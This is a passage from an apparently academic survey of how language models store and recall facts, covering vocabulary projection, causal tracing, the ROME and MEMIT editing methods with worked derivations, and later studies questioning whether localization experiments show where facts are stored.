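Geva, Schuster and colleagues themselves called it naive to assume that all layers use the same space, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists this assumption as the method's primary limitation. But the projection correctly gives a neuron's direct contribution at any depth. Even a neuron in layer 2 adds *m·vU* to the final scores at its own position, up to the rescaling by layer normalization. The projection leaves out everything that later layers do after reading the neuron's output.

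For factual recall, that may be most of the effect. What a neuron writes at "le" reaches "downtown" only through attention heads, and each head applies its own matrix on the way. The relevant reading for a single head is therefore

$$v\,W_{OV}\,U$$

A value vector could supply "Seattle" to the final position even if "Seattle" ranks far down the vector's own token list. "Seattle" could also be the top token of a value vector that no later head uses.

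The tuned lens can correct for a difference in basis by learning an affine map for each layer and applying it before projecting onto the vocabulary, as *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains. Because a learned map can do some of the model's computation itself, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) allows only a rescaling and an offset for each coordinate. It studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations, and finds that they can steer a model when the logit lens can't decode the answer.

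Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how well projection describes a neuron's effect. A language model turned the projection's top and bottom tokens into a short description. The experimenters then amplified the neuron while the model being studied wrote text, and a judge tried to pick that text out of three using the description, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions from projection usually did better than descriptions based on the texts that activate a neuron most, but they did worse in early layers. For MLP layers, even the good methods succeeded only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for residual stream features.

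On the input side, the ranking reversed. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from activating texts correctly predicted which sentences would activate the neuron more in 85.6% of cases, compared with 71.2% for descriptions from projection. In one example, a feature responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war", so explaining it requires both its input and its output. Projection also reveals little about features that no word expresses, such as a token's position in the text.

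### Several word lists in one neuron

If a neuron serves several purposes, its top tokens may show only the strongest of them or a confusing mixture. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, replace the single list with many. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to the original weight vector whose token scores have high kurtosis. Kurtosis is large when a few values lie very far from the rest, which here means that the direction strongly affects a few tokens and barely touches the others. For a weight vector *w*, the method searches for a rotated vector *v* that minimizes

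$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards a sharply peaked list, and the cosine term keeps the search close to the neuron's weight vector. After each search, ROTATE masks the tokens that made the list peak and starts again, 50 times per weight vector.

Other researchers had already tied some neurons to single concepts, and removing those neurons made models worse at generating knowledge about the concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers, which is the reason for using kurtosis.

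In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, text that matched one of ROTATE's directions activated the neuron significantly more than other text for 46% to 71% of directions, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders. Masking the top tokens of the plain projection and reading further down the list did no better than chance in Gemma, so the lower-ranked tokens don't reliably show a neuron's other roles.

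Avrahamy and colleagues tested the output side by removing one direction from a neuron's output vector and having the model put the remaining vector into words. The removed direction's tokens became 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different direction made them slightly more common. This shows that the word lists can be separated within the vector, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each one changes the model's answers on ordinary prompts, where the neuron's output first passes through the later layers.

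## Causal tracing and the edit that tests it

Vocabulary projection shows which words a neuron favors, but the model may barely use that neuron when it answers a given question. Causal tracing starts from a correct answer and looks for the internal states that the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues adapted it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

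### The three runs

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", in all three runs. The clean run supplies the saved states. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer, instead of naming a different landmark. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, so the model usually can't identify the subject, but the embeddings of "is in downtown" are unchanged.

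The third run uses the same noise but resets one state to its clean value, for example the residual stream at "le" after layer 15. The later layers compute an answer from one clean state and many corrupted ones.

Let *P*[*o*] be the probability of the correct object in the clean run and *P*\*[*o*] its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect (TE) of the noise and the indirect effect (IE) of a state *h* are

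$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is the probability that the noise destroys, and the indirect effect is the part that one clean state brings back.

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The clean figure is low because a completion counted as correct if it named the object before any other capitalized word, even if the model gave the object a modest probability.

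Restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. (An appendix gives the same peak as a rise to 15.0%, which would be only about 6.5 points.) Restoring states at the last prompt token in the final layers also had large effects, as expected, since the model computes its prediction there. The new finding was the strong effect at the last subject token, more than 30 layers before the output.

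The last subject token isn't decisive for every fact. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the clean state matters at "Mitsubishi" but not at "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame", so the model's answer may be a guess based on the French title.

### MLP layers on the path

The residual stream mixes the output of attention and MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored the two kinds of output separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best run of ten MLP layers recovered 6.6 points, while attention recovered 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, with a peak around layer 32. Ten layers are a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so these results identify a region of the network rather than a single layer.

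A clean state at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", might help because it already contains "Seattle", or because later MLP layers can use it to look the city up. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" separates these cases by inserting the clean state while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run. This prevents later MLP layers from processing the clean state. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such change. This suggests that a clean early state helps because the middle MLP layers process it, and that the state in higher layers already contains the result.

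The severing test is stronger evidence for the MLP layers' role than restoring states is, because a restored state also includes the output of the attention heads that assembled the name.

The pattern survived some changes to the noise, such as matching its mean and covariance to those of real embeddings or also corrupting the token after the subject. Much weaker noise made the total effect so small that it was hard to measure anything. Traces of GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar, though early-layer attention at the last subject token mattered more than it did in GPT-2 XL.

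### The localized hypothesis

Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the model recalls a fact in the MLPs of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject. In their account, each of these MLPs takes an input that encodes the subject and outputs memorized properties of that subject. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention heads in higher layers copy the sum to the end of the prompt.

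The further conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact rests partly on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect on its behavior. The tracing can't establish this conjecture, since it needed ten layers at once to find a clear MLP effect. Editing one layer can at least test whether that layer can supply a whole new fact.

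### The output matrix as an associative memory

To write a fact into an MLP layer, Meng and colleagues needed a model of how the layer stores one. They treated the output matrix, the second of the MLP's two matrices, as a linear associative memory. This idea, which Kohonen and Anderson each described in 1972, is older than the view that each neuron has its own key and value vectors. Here the key is the full list of neuron activations, 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and the value is the vector that the matrix produces from that list. A fact therefore corresponds to a pattern of activity across the whole layer and does not need its own neuron.

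Write keys and values as columns, and let *W* be the output matrix. Given keys *K* = [*k*₁ | *k*₂ | …] and the values *V* that belong to them, the best memory is the matrix that minimizes the squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖². It satisfies

$$W C = V K^{\top}, \qquad C = K K^{\top}$$

Now suppose the edit should make the key of the Space Needle, *k*\*, produce a new value *v*\* that leads to "Paris". The new matrix should still minimize the squared error on the old keys, under the condition that it maps *k*\* exactly to *v*\*. A vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, enforces the condition, and setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

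$$\hat{W} C = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of *C*, which is symmetric, yields the update:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The formula for Λ follows from requiring that *Ŵk*\* equal *v*\*. Its numerator is the old matrix's error on the new fact, and its denominator scales that error so that the edited matrix produces *v*\* exactly. The update is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a rank-one matrix, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one form to identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

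The derivation doesn't need its assumption that training left *W* at the least-squares optimum for some set of memories, which nobody can check. If *V* is defined as the layer's current outputs, *W* fits it perfectly, and the same formula gives the edit that changes those outputs the least.

### A worked example

Take two keys, *k*₁ = (1, 0) for the Space Needle and *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for the Willis Tower. They overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The matrix *C* and its inverse are

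$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

so *C*⁻¹*k*₁ = (1, −0.75). The dot product of this row with *k*₁ is 1, and its dot product with *k*₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The edit therefore changes the output for the Space Needle by exactly the desired amount and leaves the Willis Tower untouched.

A simpler update would use *k*₁ itself as the row, as plain gradient descent does when it adds an error signal times the input. It would also edit the Space Needle fact, but 60% of the change would carry over to the Willis Tower. If the edit added 10 units in the "Paris" direction for the Space Needle, it would add 6 for the Willis Tower.

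Two dimensions can hold two keys without interference, but not three. If we add *k*₃ = (0, 1) for the Golden Gate Bridge, the row (1, −0.75) leaks −0.75 of the change into the bridge. Recomputing *C* with all three keys and scaling the result gives the row (1, −0.29), which leaks 0.37 into the Willis Tower and −0.29 into the bridge. The squared leaks sum to 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the simple update and 0.56 for the row computed without the bridge.

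Real layers are in this second situation. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 activation patterns, far more than the layer's 6,400 dimensions, so ROME can only minimize interference. They sampled these patterns from every kind of token in Wikipedia articles, so the estimate gives no special protection to subjects that resemble the edited one.

The algebra applies to any matrix that maps inputs to outputs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to several linear maps in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. So the reason for choosing MLP layers in GPT-2 XL has to come from the tracing.

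### Finding the key and the value

To find the key *k*\*, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the neuron activations at the name's last token. The random texts make the key depend less on what comes before the name. Without them, the overall score on the main benchmark was 86.1 instead of 89.2.

To find *v*\*, ROME keeps the weights fixed and searches for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when substituted for the MLP output at "le". Gradient descent adjusts the vector for up to 20 steps. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower. ROME then inserts the pair into the output matrix with the formula above. The whole edit took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

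The search for *v*\* runs through all the later layers, so it finds whatever vector those layers will turn into "Paris". That vector may be very different from the one the layer would have learned from text about a Space Needle in Paris.

### CounterFact

To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each contains a false fact to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true one, such as that Gazi University is headquartered in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Earlier benchmarks often tested changes that the model already scored as plausible, which made editing look easy.

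The dataset provides three measures of how well edits work. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the original one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score is the same measure on other wordings of that prompt. The neighborhood score uses other subjects that share the original object, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which is also in Ankara. It is the share of these subjects for which the original object remains more probable than the new one.

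The table shows results on GPT-2 XL for 7,500 records, with one edit at a time.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
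| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The unedited model gets 78.1% of the neighbors right, so ROME's 75.4% is a loss of less than three points. The other methods failed to carry over to new wordings, damaged the neighbors, or did both. The knowledge neuron method of Dai and colleagues barely worked, but they had developed it for BERT, and this test used another group's implementation with default settings.

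Efficacy only compares the probabilities of the old and new objects, so a model could score 100% without predicting the new one. Here the edited model does predict it, since the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt. On paraphrases, the gap was 62.7 points.

After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, so the edit changed more than the location itself. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model sometimes described the game as part of Microsoft Office, which Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the restricted fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times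 less likely to rate it as more fluent. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location doesn't change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

### Editing at other layers and tokens

If the tracing found the right place, edits elsewhere should work less well. Meng and colleagues applied ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and their paraphrase and neighborhood scores were both highest in the middle layers. Generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to the center of the MLP effect in the tracing. They used layer 18 for all the GPT-2 XL results above.

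Editing attention weights at layer 33, near the peak of the attention effect at the end of the prompt, taught the model to repeat that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model still called it a symbol of France. A ROME edit changed that answer too.

The sweep shows that, averaged over many facts, the region that tracing identifies is a good one to edit. For individual facts, though, the best layer to edit could be far from the layer with the largest tracing effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also disputes that a successful edit confirms where a fact was stored.

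### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with each other. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It changes thousands of facts at once by spreading each edit over several layers, which they chose with the severing test. In GPT-J, freezing the MLP outputs made the largest difference in layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT edits those six.

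For each fact, MEMIT first finds a change to the residual stream after layer 8, at the last subject token, that makes the model predict the new object. It then updates layer 3 to supply a sixth of this change, recomputes the activations, updates layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues through layer 8, which supplies the rest.

The update at each layer is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

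Here the columns of *K*₁ are the keys of all the new facts, *R* contains the error on each fact, and *C*₀ is the matrix that protects old keys, multiplied by an adjustable weight. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require an exact fit. For a single fact, its update points in the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. With the two keys from the worked example and *C*₀ equal to *C*, it would make exactly half the requested change to *k*₁. A larger weight protects old behavior better but makes the edits less likely to succeed.

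After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbors. The unedited model scored 83.5% on neighbors. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left all three scores at about 50%. ROME worked well up to about 10 edits and had started to deteriorate at 32. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT, probably because it fits each new fact exactly.

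Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried editing different sets of layers. Editing more layers within the region improved all three scores, while editing late MLP layers or attention layers gave considerably worse results. The improvement from editing several layers fits the tracing, where single MLP layers had almost no effect. It fits less well with the conjecture that one middle layer is as good as any other for storing a complete fact, though that conjecture concerns single facts and this test inserted many.

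Making many edits in one batch also damages the model less than making them one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J sequentially and found that the neighborhood score fell continuously. Some MEMIT edits failed, but the model deteriorated more gradually than with ROME, where a single edit could sometimes disable it.

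### Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models released between 2019 and 2022. Later work often assumes that other models have the same region. For example, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) runs MEMIT on layers 5 to 10 of a LLaMA model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly.

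They first repeated the restoration experiment. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLP layers had large effects at the last subject token. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, early attention layers had large effects instead. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, so this result isn't evidence about DeepSeek's own architecture.

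The severing test gave a different result. For each model, Choe and colleagues severed the attention or MLP layer where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss from severing MLP | Loss from severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

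By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues suspect that severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can reach a position through other attention layers when one is frozen. They therefore ran a third test, setting the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero at the last subject token. They then measured what share of the model's top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLP layers sharply reduced this share in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and zeroing the early attention layers did the same in the two Qwen-based models.

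Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers and that editing methods for these models should target attention. The evidence that these layers store facts is weaker than the evidence that they matter for recall. Early attention could collect information that the MLP layers need to look up a fact, in which case removing the attention would ruin the answer even if the MLP layers stored every fact. This would also explain why severing the MLP layers has such a large effect on Qwen.

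One version of that explanation is that attention has to join the tokens of a long name. The study tested this with 100 prompts whose subjects are single tokens, and early attention still had large effects in the Qwen-based models. In all models, however, part of the effect moved to the token after the subject, so attention may do more at this stage than assemble names. An edit to Qwen's attention weights that carried over to paraphrases and left facts about neighboring subjects unchanged would be better evidence that those weights store facts, but the study didn't include one.

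The differences also only partly follow model families. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large as well, and knocking it out reduced the share of related words in LLaMA-3.2-3B but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model behaved like other LLaMA models, which suggests that a model mostly keeps the pattern of its base model.

Choe and colleagues looked for a design choice that could explain the pattern and found none. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have MLP layers of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 neurons), yet LLaMA relies more on early MLP layers and Qwen more on early attention. In both models, several attention heads share keys and values. Neither the number of attention heads nor vocabulary size distinguished the two groups of models.

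## Whether localization experiments show where a fact is stored

Causal tracing restores activations, but Meng and colleagues drew a conclusion about weights. That step depends on several claims. Applied to the Space Needle, they are:

1. GPT-2 XL recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle and doesn't guess it from cues in the prompt.
2. Restoring an activation picks out the component that supplies "Seattle" in an ordinary run.
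3. The location that tracing finds belongs to the fact, so it stays the same when the wording or the task changes.
4. The layer that tracing picks out is the best layer to edit.
5. A successful edit confirms that the layer stored the fact.

### Recall or guesswork

A model can complete a prompt correctly without knowing anything about its subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that never learned where Lindgren was born might still answer "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish.

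They inspected the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which many interpretability studies have reused. For 510 of them (42%), the model probably relies on cues of this kind. For 365 (30%), the subject has so few Wikipedia page views that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact. The two groups may overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

Saynova and colleagues built new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models so they could trace each kind of prediction separately. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three answers for at least five wordings of the same question.

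| Kind of prediction | How they chose the prompts | MLP layers that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known real subjects, confident and correct answer, no surface cue | Middle layers |
| Heuristics | Invented names with one surface cue, confident answer | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | Real subjects, answer of the right type but not confident | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |
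| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a name or number | Middle layers |

The pattern that Meng and colleagues reported therefore still appears on the prompts where the model most plausibly recalls a fact, but it also appears in ordinary text, where there is no fact to complete. Part of the tracing effect could come from general processing of a sentence's subject in the middle MLP layers. However, blocking attention between positions distinguished exact recall from ordinary text, so the two aren't the same process throughout.

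The heuristics prompts use invented people, so the model has no stored facts about them. They show what the model does when it has only a cue, but not what it does with prompts about Astrid Lindgren, where a stored fact and a cue lead to the same answer.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a tool for tracing and editing facts, to examine GPT-2 XL's intermediate predictions for the running example, "The Space Needle is located in downtown". "Seattle" was already among the top ten tokens at layer 3, probably because early layers associate it with "downtown". When the researchers moved "downtown" earlier in the sentence, "Seattle" no longer appeared that early.

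### Noise and replacement

Adding noise to the subject removes its identity, but it also gives the model inputs unlike any it saw in training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether this affects factual recall results in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts whose subjects have the same number of tokens, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They corrupted each prompt either with noise or by swapping in the other subject, and restored five neighboring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token.

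The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise, and the gap remained whichever metric was used.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head in the first layer normally helps by detecting the repeated name. When the prompt was corrupted with noise, patching scored this head as harmful, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Patching didn't score the head as harmful when the prompt was corrupted by replacing words instead.

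The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise hides that the subject is a landmark, while replacement only changes which landmark it is. With noise, the measured effect of restoring an activation therefore includes the effect of recovering general information that any landmark would supply. So the peak at layer 16 may be real but only partly due to information about the particular city. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that results from noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak.

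The results also depend on how success is measured. Noise makes the probability of the correct answer low, so a component that works against that answer could easily look unimportant because it can't lower the probability much further. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss such components. They recommend the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one and has no lower limit.

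### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together makes a fact look more localized than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone.

The softmax function alone could produce such a difference. Suppose only "Seattle" and "Chicago" compete, and after corruption the score of "Seattle" is 4 lower than that of "Chicago", which gives "Seattle" a probability of 1.8%. Suppose also that restoring each of five MLP layers adds 1 to its score. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 points, so the five separate gains add up to about 15 points. Restoring all five layers together raises the probability to 73.1%, a gain of 71 points.

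Both numbers are correct, but the 71 points come from the five layers together. No layer contributed more than the others, and the experiment provides no evidence that the middle one in particular stores the fact.

### Patching one direction

Some experiments patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole vector, to test whether that direction carries the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this test can give misleading results.

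A small example shows how. Let an activation have two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Space Needle and −1 for the Willis Tower, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both, but later layers would answer "Seattle" if it were 1. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and neither contributes anything to the answer. Now patch the Willis Tower run along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, using

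$$h' = h_W + \big((h_S - h_W)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where *h* with subscript *S* is the Space Needle activation and *h* with subscript *W* is the Willis Tower activation. Their difference is (2, 0), whose dot product with *v* is √2. The patch adds √2·*v* = (1, 1), so the new activation is (0, 1) and the model answers "Seattle". The patch has succeeded at a place that the model doesn't use for this fact. It took information from a coordinate that nothing reads and moved it to a coordinate that is normally silent.

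ROME can have the same problem, because its search accepts any vector that later layers turn into the new answer. It could choose a vector like (0, 1), in a direction the layer never contributed to before the edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda linked their illusion to rank-one edits and proposed it as an explanation for why edits work at layers where tracing finds little.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions.

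The illusion matters more for editing than for tracing, regardless of who is right about how common it is. Causal tracing restores entire outputs, and in the example, patching the entire activation gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer and so exposes the illusion. ROME instead chooses a new direction for each fact.

### One fact in several wordings

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, rephrasing the question shouldn't change the result. Benz and colleagues tested this on a few facts in GPT-2 XL.

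| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the clean activations at "Tower" are identical in both. Tracing still identified layers that were four apart. Unless the random noise caused the difference, it must come from how the model uses those activations when it processes the rest of the sentence.

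These are hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues say that the variation needs closer study. The results also all fell between layers 12 and 20 of 48. Averages over many facts look steadier. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) split the traced facts in each of four models into three groups by the model's confidence. The effect was strongest for the most confident group, but in every group it peaked at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers. Tracing may therefore identify a region for facts in general but not a layer for any particular fact.

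### One fact in several tasks

The wordings above are all prompts for the model to complete. A model can also use a fact to answer an open question, choose from four options or judge whether a statement is true. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model uses the same stored fact for all of these tasks.

Their first experiment followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 training checkpoints, using 230 facts and six tasks. Suppose the model first answers an open question about the Space Needle at checkpoint 40 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 60. If both tasks use one store, the model should answer the multiple-choice question about the Space Needle by checkpoint 60. In general, if *E*(*f*, *t*) is the checkpoint at which the model first reliably gives fact *f* in task *t*, a shared store predicts

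$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where the first term in the maximum is the earliest checkpoint at which the fact appears in any other task, and the second is the checkpoint at which the model becomes competent at task *t*.

The prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 pairs of fact and task. Changing the threshold for reliable answers left the figure close to 50%. The failures also had a direction. Facts that the model could already produce in its own words appeared in other tasks on time in 40% to 90% of cases, while facts that it could only recognize among options or in statements did so in 3% to 42%. (These ranges leave out true-or-false judgments as the target task, where both rates were higher.)

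This doesn't rule out a single store. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent at a task once it answered reliably for a quarter of the facts. A model at that point may still be learning the task, and it could fail on the other facts because it can't yet use what it has stored.

Their second experiment looked inside three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each fact and task, an optimizer searched through all MLP neurons and attention heads for a small set that met three conditions:

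- Switching the set off should destroy the answer.
- Copying the set's activations into a prompt with the subject removed should bring the answer back.
- Neither step should affect other facts in the same task, or the same fact in other tasks.

The search found such sets. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and task by 29% to 89%, and on everything else by at most 8%. Copying the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the subject was removed. Elhelo and colleagues tested the sets on wordings that the search hadn't used, so the sets aren't just fitted to particular prompts.

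The sets of components for different tasks don't overlap because the method excluded components it had already chosen for another task. The search was also explicitly optimized to leave other tasks intact. A useful control would be to split one task's wordings into two arbitrary groups and search for a separate set for each. If that search also succeeded, separate sets for separate tasks would be much weaker evidence of separate storage. Even without this control, the experiment shows that one can disable a fact in one task and leave it available in others. An experimenter who disabled one set and tested only completions could wrongly conclude that its components hold the fact.

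The models could also often recover a disabled fact by reasoning. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, switching off a task's own set of components cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Switching off the most damaging set from another task cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for reasoned ones. This supports Elhelo and colleagues' view that reasoning draws on components that the model uses for other tasks. It also means that a set can be necessary for a direct answer without being the only place the model can get the fact.

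### Traced layers and the best layers to edit

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, in the region where tracing effects were largest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests whether this holds for individual facts. If it does, an edit at layer 13 should work better on a fact whose trace peaks at that layer than on a fact whose trace peaks at layer 5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and computed a rewrite score, the achieved share of the largest possible improvement:

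$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

If an edit raises the probability of the new object from 1% to 90%, the rewrite score is 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90. For the same fact and layer, they also measured the tracing effect, which is how much of the lost probability was restored by tracing. They traced windows of five MLP layers and used the token with the largest effect. They then fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect or both.

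| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The causal tracing effect explains 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in edit success than the choice of edited layer does alone. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layer 6 still worked.

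ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between that layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with paraphrase and neighborhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset and with a localization method that zeroes activations.

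"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tested versions of the editing problem that were more like tracing. Besides inserting a false fact, the experiments included erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it had given when the subject was noisy, and making it give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. They were repeated with MEMIT and two kinds of restricted fine-tuning. Tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance in editing success. The clearest relationship, about 3 points, came from fine-tuning the model to answer correctly when the subject was noisy, which is the closest match to causal tracing but has little practical use. Knowing where tracing located a fact didn't help even with erasing it.

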